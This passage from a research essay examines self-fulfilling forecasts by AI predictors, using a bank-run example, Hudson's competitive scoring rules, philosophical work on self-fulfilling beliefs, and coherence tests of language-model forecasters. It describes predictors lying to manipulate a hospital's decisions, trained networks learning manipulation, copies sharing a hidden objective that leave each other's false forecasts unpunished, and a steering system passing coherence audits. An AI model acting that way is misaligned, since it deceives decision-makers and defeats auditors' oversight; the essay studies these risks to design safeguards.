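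They do suggest a way to make the predictor's answers well defined. It could forecast a world in which people see forecasts from a simple, fixed forecaster instead of its own. If the simple forecaster always gives the bank a 0.5 chance of a run, the predictor's only possible answer is f(0.5), or 0.476. Depositors who read 0.476 would run with probability 0.446, so the answer would be off by three percentage points. The answer also depends on which simple forecaster is chosen. One that always gave 0.8 would lead the predictor to report 0.821, and publishing that would make a run about 84 per cent likely.

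Hudson and Treutlein also ask whether a predictor would treat each question separately or consider how one answer affects later questions. They mention a hybrid, which they think unlikely, that treats questions separately but breaks ties by the effect on its other predictions. This hybrid would matter in the bank run, where 0.1 and 0.9 tie under both of the usual scores. If a bank failure made later questions easier to predict, the hybrid could announce 0.9 without lowering its score on the current question.

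Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story about the disagreement over what training produces, in which the makers of the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to predict everything, start to worry that it is shaping events. His *Partial Agency* (2019) relates stop-gradients to game-theoretic equilibria. A player's strategy affects the payoff both directly and through what the other players know about it, but an equilibrium treats only the direct effect as something the player can optimise. A predictor with a stop-gradient is a partial agent in this sense, because it optimises its forecast but not the effect the forecast has.

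Readers of the story argued over whether the machine would learn to look for self-fulfilling forecasts. One side held that nothing would lead it to identify the metal box in its world model as itself, and that its own answer isn't available to it while it is still computing that answer. The other side replied that a network is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to predict the box, and that training favours simple networks. If the machine kept learning from events it had influenced, training would also favour versions that found forecasts that came true. The simplicity argument seems plausible but is hard to settle by reasoning alone, because it depends on what a particular network represents and how.

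The discussion also produced a case in which a self-fulfilling forecast arises even though no part of the machine looks for one. A user tends to do whatever the machine predicts, provided they can see how, and keeps asking it what they will do. Its forecasts make their behaviour a little more regular, it learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behaviour more regular still, until they reach a fixed point that neither the user nor the machine was looking for.

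A predictor's expectations about its own answer can have the same effect, as with the Predictor that was certain the announcement would be 0.9. If the newspaper's network models the paper as always printing the most alarming forecast that will come true, it answers 0.9 and is right, even though the preference for alarm exists only in the network's model of the system. Stop-gradients don't prevent this, because the network is optimizing only for accuracy.

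### Predictors that compete

Boeken and colleagues showed that asking for a separate conditional forecast for each possible response can remove the forecasts' influence on the event. But somebody then uses the forecasts to choose a response, and a predictor can lie to affect that choice. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) proposes to prevent this by scoring predictors against one another.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient dies with probability 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. If the hospital asks for one number, no forecast is self-consistent, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70 per cent. That forecast does not trigger extra care, so the patient very probably dies. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

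Suppose the hospital instead asks for the risk of death with and without extra care, chooses the option with the lower forecast, and scores only that forecast. If the predictor truthfully says 0.2 with care and 0.9 without it, the patient gets the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it says 0.95 with care and 0.9 without it, the patient doesn't get the care. The expected error is then 0.09, which is lower because death without care is more certain than recovery with it. The hospital can't discover that the 0.95 was false, because it never observes what would have happened with care. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both prevent such lies and let the decision-maker always take the best option. Hudson builds on this result.

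With two predictors, the hospital can reward each one with the difference between its own score and its rival's. For each option, the hospital considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose both predictors tell the lie above, and one then switches to the truth, forecasting 0.2 with care. The hospital now gives the care, and the truthful predictor has an expected squared error of 0.16, while its rival, which forecast 0.95, has one of 0.72. The truthful predictor gains by switching, so the shared lie cannot be an equilibrium. A predictor that made the worse option look good would lose in the same way, because the hospital would choose that option and then score the false forecast.

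Competition also removes the reward for making the world more predictable. When one option is easier to predict, both predictors score better on it by the same amount, so the gain cancels out. In his main theorem, Hudson proves that if there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and each predictor reports the true probabilities for that option. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers have to build them in.

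The number of options can be very large if they have to describe everything a forecast might influence. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, which leaves the predictor free to influence the choice of dish. A search that repeatedly splits the options in half needs about 20 comparisons for a million options, and Hudson proves that this search preserves the incentives.

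The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the highest predicted value. Hudson let the training algorithm count the effect of each forecast on the decision, to give the networks every opportunity to learn manipulation. The networks trained without competition learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Their accuracy on the action taken rose to the highest level of any group, but their accuracy across all actions first improved and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained in competition kept improving on both measures of accuracy. The manipulative networks would have ranked first if they had been judged only by outcomes that occurred.

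In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the forecast's influence from training. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network worked faster and reduced manipulation further, possibly because the more accurate forecast scores better if its action is chosen. Changing the score and the decision rule made no major difference. All of the experiments used a toy environment, and Hudson names more complex settings with real data as the next step. The theorems also assume that the predictors have the same information, although the networks that disagreed slightly did not become dishonest.

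The scheme suits the bank run less well than the hospital, because thousands of depositors can't commit to a rule for using the forecasts as the hospital can. Suppose the newspaper nevertheless asks two predictors for the probability of a run, prints the average and pays each according to how much smaller its squared error is than its rival's. If both say 0.9, each earns zero. If one switches to 0.1, the printed average falls to 0.5 and the probability of a run becomes 0.476. That is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, so the predictor that switched has a positive expected payment. When both say 0.1, neither can raise its expected payment by switching, and this is the only equilibrium.

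This outcome is good for the bank only because the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.9 lies below the unstable answer at 0.6. If the unstable answer were at 0.4, the same competition would lead both predictors to 0.9. Neither predictor has a stake in what happens to the bank, and neither gains from making the world predictable. The newspaper's decision to print the average determines which self-consistent answer the predictors reach.

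Competition also works only if each predictor aims to outscore the other. Two copies of one network may share a hidden objective, and if both put it ahead of their score, each can leave the other's false forecast unpunished. In the hospital case, pursuing that objective would require a false forecast, which the hospital could detect by sometimes trying the option that both predictors advise against. In the bank run, however, two copies that agree on 0.9 each score zero, as they would if they agreed on 0.1, and their forecast comes true.

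## Whether one of the self-consistent answers is the honest one

If the evidence favours 0.1 in the bank-run example, a newspaper that prints 0.9 has made a mistake, and a good enough auditor could find it. If the evidence favours none of the self-consistent answers, the choice between them has to depend on something else. Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of what to believe when your belief affects whether it is true, though in their cases the believer and the audience are usually the same person. According to *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011), philosophers of science had ignored self-fulfilling predictions since the 1970s because most of them thought the problems were minor or easy to avoid.

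### Whether to prefer the most accurate answer

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a man, Bob, who is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence improves his chance of success, which always equals his *credence* in success (his degree of belief, between 0 and 1). His reaction function is therefore f(p) = p, so every credence he could have is self-consistent.

These credences still differ in expected accuracy. With credence x, Bob succeeds with probability x, which leaves a squared error of (1 − x)², and fails with probability 1 − x, which leaves one of x². On average this gives

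x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

The result is 0.25 at x = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, and zero at both 0 and 1. If Bob only wants an accurate belief, he should be certain, but being certain he will fail is just as good as being certain he will succeed.

Greater accuracy seems a poor reason to believe either. Suppose Bob's credence is 0.7. A bystander who knows how confident he feels will also put his chance at 0.7, so he isn't making a mistake that better information would correct. Moving to 1 would make him more accurate only because his leap would become easier to predict. In the same way, a meteorologist who could switch off the rain would make perfect forecasts without understanding the weather any better. Accuracy also doesn't lead to a single answer, since 0 and 1 tie under squared error, as 0.1 and 0.9 do in the bank run. A different proper scoring rule could break the tie, but for reasons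 unrelated to Bob.

One can also compare credences while holding Bob's chance fixed. If the chance is 0.7, a credence of y has an expected squared error of (y − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at y = 0.7. Bob's credence then has the lowest expected error when the error is calculated from that credence, and so would any other credence he might have had. The usual accuracy arguments for obeying the laws of probability hold the facts fixed in this way.

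Also in 2013, Michael Caie gave an example of what can happen if one counts the influence of a belief instead. In it, a sentence B says that Yuri's credence in B is below 0.5. If his credence is 0.5 or more, B is false, and otherwise it is true. The reaction function therefore drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5, so no credence is self-consistent.

| Yuri's credence in B | His credence in not-B | B is | Total squared error |
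|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2.00 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.52 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| **0.5** | **1** | **false** | **0.25** |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2.00 |

The most accurate pair of credences adds up to 1.5, and the best pair that adds up to 1 has twice the error. Caie argued that it can therefore be rational to have incoherent credences. But if Yuri treats his credences as prices, he will pay $1.50 for two tickets that together are certain to return $1. If he compares credences while holding the sentence's truth value fixed, no credence is stable. At a credence of 0.5 the sentence is false, so 0 looks better, but at 0 the sentence is true, so 1 looks better.

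Expected accuracy does not pick out one honest answer for Bob, Yuri or the bank run, whether we hold the facts fixed or count the forecast's influence on them. Holding the facts fixed permits exactly the self-consistent credences, which means every credence for Bob, three in the bank run and none for Yuri. Counting influence narrows the choice, but it leaves Bob with two extremes and makes Yuri incoherent. In the bank run, under squared error, it recommends announcing 1, which isn't self-consistent.

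### What the evidence permits

Many philosophers accept *Uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence permits at most one attitude towards any proposition. Matthew Kopec argued against it in 2015 using self-fulfilling beliefs. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* (Ross 2021) quotes a version by Kopec and Michael Titelbaum in which God has convinced you that she is all-powerful. She promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Either belief would certainly be true, so your evidence seems to permit either.

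Raleigh (2017), in *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, gives a case without outside intervention. An android has just been switched on for the first time. All its beliefs so far are innate, and it knows this innately. It also knows that if it formed the belief "I have at least one belief that isn't innate", that belief would be true. Raleigh argues that, on the same evidence, the android may either keep its innate view that the sentence is false or form the new belief that it is true. Forming the new belief makes it true at once. If some mechanism first had to change the world to make the belief true, the android would knowingly hold a false belief in the meantime. A forecast such as "there will be a run next month" doesn't face this problem, because it is only about what happens after the forecast appears.

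Raleigh relies on the principle that you may believe something if you know your belief would be true. In his version for degrees of belief, you may have a credence of n in an event if you know the event would then have probability n. A companion principle forbids a credence of n if you know the probability would then be different from n.

If we treat the newspaper's announcement as its credence, the first principle permits 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The second forbids every other number, including the baseline of 0.3, because the probability of a run is 0.246 if the newspaper announces 0.3. Raleigh compares his principles with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires your credence to match what you take the objective chance to be. Raleigh's first principle only permits credences. It could hardly require all three here, since nobody can be obliged to hold three different credences in the same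 event.

A critic could reply that evidence bears on what is true, not on what would be true if you believed it. Raleigh answers that you would then be allowed to believe something even when you knew that believing it would make it false. This answer supports the companion principle more than the first one, because you can consistently hold that a forecast must not falsify itself and still deny that a forecast is justified just because it would come true. Self-consistency would then be necessary but not sufficient, and there might be some further ground for choosing among the self-consistent forecasts.

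Drake (2017) makes a more cautious argument in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*. In Drake's example, Ian has a life-threatening illness and knows that he will survive if he believes he will and die if he believes he won't. He has no other evidence, and he is torn about whether he wants to survive. Suspending judgement, the standard advice when evidence is evenly balanced, is the only option that doesn't guarantee him a true belief. Drake restricts the claim to cases where the reasons on both sides are equal. A newspaper with strong independent evidence that the bank is safe could not use this argument to defend printing 0.9.

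Ross accepts that the Canberra case refutes Uniqueness as usually stated, so he limits the thesis to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether one holds them. He considers this a small concession. People mainly defend Uniqueness because they object to arbitrary beliefs, and he doesn't think the Canberra case involves the kind of arbitrariness they worry about. That seems fair when only the believer is affected. Depositors have more reason to complain, because an arbitrary choice by the newspaper can decide whether their bank fails.

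The limited thesis still covers a large part of the newspaper's task. The probability that a run would follow an announcement of 0.9 doesn't depend on anyone's private estimate of it, so the evidence can single out one value for f(0.9), and likewise for every other point on the curve. But the evidence might not favor any one of the points where the curve crosses the diagonal over the others.

Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* rejects the permission altogether. In Marxen's example, you have good evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, but you also know that if you strongly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away. The belief would come true, but it seems plainly irrational. Marxen distinguishes evidence that something is true from evidence that it would be true if you believed it, and holds that rationality guides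 us to true propositions rather than true beliefs.

Marxen's argument depends on the claim that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true. So if it were rational to believe that you'll never use your toothbrush again, it would be rational to buy a new one on the way home, even though you have evidence that the old one is good for another month. Many philosophers accept some version of this claim. Marxen points out that it conflicts with the accuracy-based theories of Caie, Richard Pettigrew and James Joyce, which would allow a high credence in such cases.

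How likely a run is depends on what the newspaper is going to print, just as the toothbrush belief is improbable only because you are unlikely to form it. So asking the newspaper to report how likely a run is, and to ignore which numbers would come true if it printed them, doesn't seem to give it a single honest answer.

### What the forecaster expects to say

If the newspaper has to print a number but hasn't decided which, it can only estimate the chance of a run by averaging over the numbers it might print, like the Predictor when no announcement is set. If it is already sure which number it will print, 0.1 or 0.9, that number is also its estimate.

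If the newspaper thinks it is equally likely to print 0.1 or 0.9, its own probability of a run is the average, 0.5. This may be a reasonable opinion to hold in private, but it would be wrong once published, because an announcement of 0.5 gives the run a probability of 0.476. Publishing 0.5 would also contradict the newspaper's expectation that it would print either 0.1 or 0.9. Unless the newspaper already expects to print a particular self-consistent number, which could be any of the three, its prior opinion will match its announcement only by luck. Asking for its sincere opinion therefore assumes that it has already made the choice the opinion was supposed to settle.

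A forecaster's past record doesn't settle which self-consistent answer it should give. If Bob has cleared seven of ten similar chasms, he can use how his confidence affects his jumps to infer roughly how confident he used to be, but not how confident he should be today. Similarly, a newspaper that has always printed the highest self-consistent number has excellent evidence that it will do so again. On that evidence a run is 90 per cent likely, and Marxen's distinction gives no reason to object to printing 0.9. But the record is only evidence of which selection rule the newspaper follows, and can't show that it should follow that rule.

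The circularity matters less when the forecaster has little influence. If depositors mostly read something else, the newspaper's expectations about its own output hardly affect its estimate. But f is then nearly flat, so there is only one self-consistent answer and no need to choose between several.

### Starting from the evidence and moving to a stable answer

One way to choose among the self-consistent answers is to start with what the evidence supports before anyone has formed a belief, then let the belief's own effects determine the outcome. Tal and Silva examine a proposal of this kind in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*. They derive it from Earl Conee's treatment of self-defeating beliefs, in which Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". He doesn't believe it, so he has conclusive evidence that it is true, but believing it would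 make it false. Conee concludes that Galileo should withhold judgement, and that strong evidence for a proposition isn't always sufficient reason to believe it. Raleigh takes a less artificial example from Roy Sorensen, the efficient market hypothesis in economics, which is roughly the idea that prices already reflect all relevant information. Good evidence supports the hypothesis, but it can be true only if a significant proportion of traders disbelieve it.

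Tal and Silva then argue that, for self-fulfilling beliefs, this approach implies that the evidence determines which attitude you should have at first, and that you should replace it with a different, stable one as soon as you adopt it. In the bank run, a comparable procedure would start at the baseline of 0.3 and re-forecast down to 0.1. Tal and Silva consider it a serious drawback that the proposal requires people to adopt attitudes they must immediately give up. They argue that anybody who accepts this might as well keep the much simpler view that belief should fit one's current evidence.

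The procedure has further problems as a way of choosing among forecasts. It needs a starting point, and the case may not supply one. God doesn't say what the weather in Canberra will do if you suspend judgement. Bob has a starting point if he already has some degree of confidence, but since f(p) = p, re-forecasting returns whatever credence he began with. In the bank run both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, so the baseline alone determines which one the procedure selects. That baseline is what would happen if the newspaper published no forecast, and it isn't obvious why it should decide which of two accurate forecasts the newspaper prints.

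One might still hope that stability at least rules out 0.6. But stability matters only to a newspaper that keeps revising its forecast, not to the accuracy of a single announcement. Suppose depositors are slightly more nervous than the newspaper thinks, so that the true probability of a run is one percentage point higher after every announcement. Then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each wrong by exactly one point. A reader who sees the forecast once has no more reason to complain about 0.6 than about the other two. (The policy of printing 0.6 may well be unwise, but that is a different complaint.)

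On balance, the permissivists seem to be right about these cases, although their argument doesn't extend to ordinary disagreements over evidence. Nobody has found a purely evidential reason to choose one self-consistent answer over the others without relying on the baseline or on what the forecaster was already going to say.

### What is left for honesty to require

If the evidence permits several beliefs, it may be acceptable for a person to choose the one they wish were true. In a passage that Marxen quotes, Joyce follows William James in accepting wishful thinking where a belief helps to make itself true. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* surveys attempts by David Velleman, Rik Peels and Andrew Reisner to show that people can believe at will in a limited range of such cases, and discusses Gregory Antill's criticism of them. This freedom is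 good for Bob, who wants to survive and so makes himself confident without breaking any rule of evidence. An AI system with a hidden objective could use the same freedom to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, also without breaking any rule of evidence.

Honesty normally means saying what you believe. By that standard, none of the three announcements in the bank run is a lie, because the system would believe whichever one it had made. A bare "0.3" would be dishonest if the system knew how depositors would respond, but "0.3 if we had printed nothing" would not be, since it remains true after people have read it. The same goes for the statement that 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would each have come true if printed alone. Evidence can settle both of these conditional statements, and Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to estimate this kind of thing. But neither statement gives the probability of a run now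 that depositors have read it. If the newspaper adds that figure, it has made a new announcement with its own reaction function.

The system can also be honest or dishonest about its reasons. If it prints 0.9 and explains that the evidence favoured 0.9 over 0.1, the explanation is false even though the forecast is accurate. It could instead tell an auditor, without the depositors hearing, that several forecasts would have come true and explain why it chose 0.9. Unlike the forecast, that account has only one correct version. But the system can give it only if it knows its selection rule, and a network that acquired its rule as a by-product of training may sincerely report the wrong rule.

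## What coherence tests can show when the answer changes the event

If a system may misreport how it chose between 0.1 and 0.9, an auditor needs a test that doesn't rely on its explanations. Coherence tests need only the system's answers to related questions, and they find real errors on ordinary questions. But when the answer affects the event, they can pass a forecast that will not come true and reject a pair of forecasts that both will.

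### How the tests work on ordinary questions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can grade, either because the system is more capable than its examiners or because the outcome is years away. The tests use rules that connect the correct answers to different questions. For example, a team can win the World Cup only if it survives the group stage, so surviving must be at least as likely as winning. A system that breaks such a rule has made at least one mistake, though the test doesn't show which answer is wrong.

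They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. For the negation check, they measured how far the probabilities of an event and its negation were from summing to 1. For conditional probabilities, they used Bayes' rule, P(A | B)P(B) = P(B | A)P(A), where both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. They scaled each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

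| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Improving one kind of coherence did not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell to 2.9 per cent, but violations of Bayes' rule rose to 68.6 per cent.

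*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* extended the list to ten checks and measured them all by the profit a trader could guarantee. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1 and about 0.01, the paper's threshold for a failure, when the answers are 0.5 and 0.6. Another check requires P(A) × P(B | A) to equal P(A and B). OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks and 41 per cent of these conditional ones on questions taken from forecasting platforms. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional check correlated with squared error at 0.92 on those questions and at 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The correlations for the negation check were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing this simplest check is weak evidence of accuracy.

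The profit measure rests on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that bets against a finite set of forecasts can guarantee a profit exactly when no single probability distribution would produce all the forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* applies this to whole sets of forecasts. Among 15 models, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while mean squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The paper also notes that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

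Newer models do well on simple coherence tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implication. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models a harder task: inferring a hidden variable from records, then averaging over its possible values. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, deviated from coherence by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or two to three percentage points near even odds. Within every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate. When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, incoherence is therefore a useful sign of inaccuracy before the outcome is known.

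### Every announcement can have coherent company

Suppose the newspaper prints its probability of a run, and an auditor then privately asks the newspaper related questions with that announcement held fixed. One question is whether the central bank will give the bank an emergency loan. Assume the loan has probability 0.8 if there is a run and 0.05 if there isn't, whatever the newspaper printed. The answers below are for four possible announcements.

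| Question | Announced 0.1 | Announced 0.3 | Announced 0.6 | Announced 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| No run | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loan, if there is a run | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Run and loan | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Loan | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Run or loan | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.62 | 0.905 |
| *Actual probability of a run* | *0.1* | *0.246* | *0.6* | *0.9* |

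Each column passes every check. In the first, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probabilities of a run and a loan add up to 0.225, the same total as those of "run and loan" and "run or loan". More questions would not help the auditor. Once the newspaper announces 0.9, depositors react in a particular way, and this results in a single probability distribution over events. If a forecaster reports that distribution correctly, no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against it, however many questions the trader bets on. The same is true after an announcement of 0.1.

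Even the 0.3 column passes the coherence tests, although 0.3 is not self-consistent. A forecaster that reports 0.3 and makes all its other answers agree with it is coherent but wrong, because the actual probability of the run is 0.246.

The link between coherence and accuracy doesn't help to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 either. Coherence is valuable on ordinary questions because it is a proxy for accuracy, which nobody can measure yet. Here both forecasts are accurate and have the same expected squared error, so even a perfect proxy would rate them equally.

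### When two correct forecasts fail

False alarms arise when the newspaper answers related questions on separate occasions. In March it prints the probability that the bank will suffer a run that month, and in April the probability that the bank will *avoid* a run that month. In this example, the reaction function is the same in both months, and depositors treat a 0.1 chance of avoiding a run exactly like a 0.9 chance of a run.

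In March the newspaper prints a 0.1 probability that the bank will have a run, and a run has probability 0.1. In April it prints a 0.1 probability that the bank will avoid a run. Depositors take this to mean that a run is very likely, so the bank avoids one with probability 0.1. Both forecasts are right, but they sum to 0.2 instead of 1. By the profit formula, the violation is about 1.02, a hundred times the threshold for a failure.

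A trader could not collect this profit. The two tickets, one on each forecast, cost 20 cents together, and a profit would be certain only if one of them had to pay a dollar. Both can lose, because one is on a run in March and the other is on no run in April. If the two months are independent, both lose with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on average the trader gets back the 20 cents the tickets cost. The negation check assumes that exactly one of the two events will happen, which is true only if both questions are about the same month and the same announcement.

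The same difficulty arises if a tester sends both questions about a single month to separate copies of a system. Each copy describes a different world, the one in which its own answer reaches depositors. Fluri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method, which asks questions in parallel, does not suit performative predictions as it stands, and that their checks do not allow for several fixed points. Later work still commonly asks each question in a fresh session, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* does to imitate users who share no context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares that arrangement with asking everything in a single chat. The choice affects what the model can take into account when it answers and, for performative questions, may also determine which answers readers see together.

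Printing both numbers together removes the false alarm. Suppose the newspaper prints p for a run and r for no run, and the run then has probability x. If both numbers are correct, p = x and r = 1 − x, so they sum to 1. If a pair fails the negation check, at least one of its numbers is therefore wrong, provided the same readers saw both before reacting.

For separate announcements, the table shows the sum of every pair of answers that would each come true.

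| | Avoids a run: 0.9 | Avoids a run: 0.4 | Avoids a run: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run: 0.1** | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Run: 0.6** | 1.5 | **1.0** | 0.7 |
| **Run: 0.9** | 1.8 | 1.3 | **1.0** |

Only the three pairs on the diagonal pass, and whether a system gives one of them depends on its selection rule. A system that always gives the lowest stable answer says 0.1 to both questions and fails. The exponential scoring rule that favoured high answers leads to about 0.9 for both, which also fails. A system that tosses a coin to choose between the stable answers for each question fails half the time.

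A system whose objective favors the bank's survival answers 0.1 and 0.9, and one whose objective favors its failure answers 0.9 and 0.1. Both pass the negation check every time. For its answers to agree across separate announcements, a system has to bring about the same outcome however the question is worded, and a hidden objective about the bank makes it do that. In this example, the check would therefore reject the system that tosses coins and pass the one whose objective is to make the bank fail.

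Passing a coherence test isn't evidence of steering, because harmless rules can pass too. Heitzig's set rule treats high and low values alike, so if it answers "between 0.1 and 0.3" for a run, it answers "between 0.7 and 0.9" for no run. A rule that picks the most uncertain answer gives 0.6 for a run and 0.4 for no run. These rules resemble a hidden objective only in that the wording of the question doesn't affect which outcome they favour.

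### Repairing incoherence can make forecasts worse

This matters for training as well as auditing, because researchers have begun to correct incoherent forecasts automatically. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) surveys several attempts, including extra rewards for consistency during training. Such corrections can work well on ordinary questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and then revise all the answers. Its revisions reduced the squared error on negation by 89 per cent and made the forecasts 9.3 per cent more accurate. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved accuracy by only 2.8 per cent.

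In the bank run, moving to the nearest coherent pair would change two correct forecasts of 0.1 to 0.5 each. If the newspaper then printed 0.5, a run would have probability 0.476, so neither new forecast would be correct.

A trained system could do better by learning to give 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.9 and 0.1. A reward for consistency is the same for both solutions. Training on it would therefore lead the system to favour one outcome for the bank across different wordings, without anyone having chosen which outcome.

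This falls short of teaching it a hidden objective. Coherence constrains answers about the same bank in the same circumstances, but not how a system treats two unrelated banks, so a system could learn to save one and ruin the other. Bengio and colleagues rely on their Predictor's lack of memory between queries to make coordinated errors harder. A consistency reward could still supply a small part of that coordination, because a fixed tendency can align answers without memory. But to steer thousands of banks in the same direction, the system would also need something that coherence does not reward.

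Training on outcomes can also change coherence as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied ten checks before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Violations fell by 15 per cent overall, but violations of the negation check rose by 46 per cent. That rise is plainly a defect on ordinary questions. If the questions had been performative and the answers announced separately, one would need to know whether each answer came true before calling it a defect.

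### When nobody acts on the test answers

Coherence tests usually take place where the answers have no influence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* used 365,100 forecasts to measure the models, and no investor had to base a decision on them. If the newspaper's system answers thousands of questions in a laboratory and depositors see none of the answers, the probability of a run stays at the baseline. A system that understands this will correctly answer 0.3 and 0.7. It passes the test, but the tester has learned nothing about which answer it would give to readers.

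Asking the system to imagine having no influence, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025, does not solve the problem. The tester is then examining the flat reaction function of a counterfactual oracle, not the reaction function of the system in use.

A system that isn't sure whether anybody will read its answer may give one that is wrong in both situations. Suppose it thinks a test and a real publication are equally likely. An answer q then agrees with its beliefs if

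q = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × f(q),

and the only solution is about 0.249. If the answer stays in the laboratory, a run has probability 0.3, and if the newspaper prints it, about 0.198. The system can still pass the negation check by giving 0.751 for no run.

Testing each answer just before release is closer to real use, but the test then changes the reaction function. Suppose an editor holds back any pair of answers that don't sum to 1. If the system proposes 0.1 for a run and 0.1 for no run, the editor prints nothing. A run then has the baseline probability of 0.3, so both answers were wrong. Fluri and colleagues describe the same kind of loop, in which a prediction assumes that people will follow a recommendation but fails because a consistency test has made them doubt it.

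### Putting the announcement into the question

These problems are smaller if the tester specifies the announcement. The question "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 0.9?" has the same correct answer in a test as in real use, as long as depositors don't see the reply. Such interventional queries also make the older checks valid again. If one question asks for the probability of a run and another for the probability of no run, both under do(answer = 0.9), the two probabilities must sum to 1 because exactly one of those outcomes will happen.

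Interventional queries also allow a check that ordinary coherence tests lack. An auditor can ask how likely it is that the bank was short of cash last month, under do(answer = 0.1) and under do(answer = 0.9). The two replies should be the same, because an announcement set from outside is no evidence about the past. If the second is higher, the Predictor is treating the announcement as evidence about the bank, and its estimated reaction function mixes the announcement's effects with what the newspaper might have known. This check finds a specific and likely error, but it doesn't test how the Predictor chooses between self-consistent answers.

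**The residual.** For a single announcement q, the auditor can compute the same residual that the Scaffold may use:

|q − Q(run | do(answer = q))|.

With an accurate Predictor, an announcement of 0.3 has a residual of 0.054, so this test flags that forecast, which passed every check in the first bank-run table. But the test cannot distinguish between the three self-consistent answers, and it relies on the Predictor's own account of what depositors would do. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows the reaction function and the person asking does not. An auditor is usually in the same position as the person asking.

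The auditor can instead run a sweep, querying every announcement the newspaper could print, as the Scaffold does in its search. In the bank run, this finds all three self-consistent answers. If the newspaper printed 0.9, the auditor learns that 0.1 would also have come true, and that the choice between them moved the bank's probability by eighty percentage points. None of the coherence tests on the published answer could have shown this. For the pupil at risk of dropping out, the sweep would show a jump and no self-consistent answer.

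A sweep shows that the forecaster had more than one self-consistent answer to choose from, but not how it chose. To learn that, the auditor would still need either the selection rule or a record of choices long enough to analyze statistically.

It is also sensitive to small errors. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the bank-run curve lies at most 0.14 above the diagonal in log-odds, hardly more than Claude Opus 5.5's average error of 0.12 in Potash's test. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but errors of that size could easily remove a self-consistent answer from the results or add one. Repeating each query and averaging the replies reduces random errors. If single replies have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 100 repetitions bring the standard error down to half a point. Doing this for all 255 announcements with eight binary digits takes 25,500 queries.

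Averaging does not remove errors that are the same every time. A Predictor that answered 0.9 to every query about a run, whatever the announcement, and 0.1 to every query about no run, would be coherent. The sweep would find a single self-consistent answer, and printing it would make it come true. Nearly all of a sweep is what Boeken and colleagues call counterfactual, meaning that it concerns announcements the newspaper never made, so it cannot be checked against the outcome.

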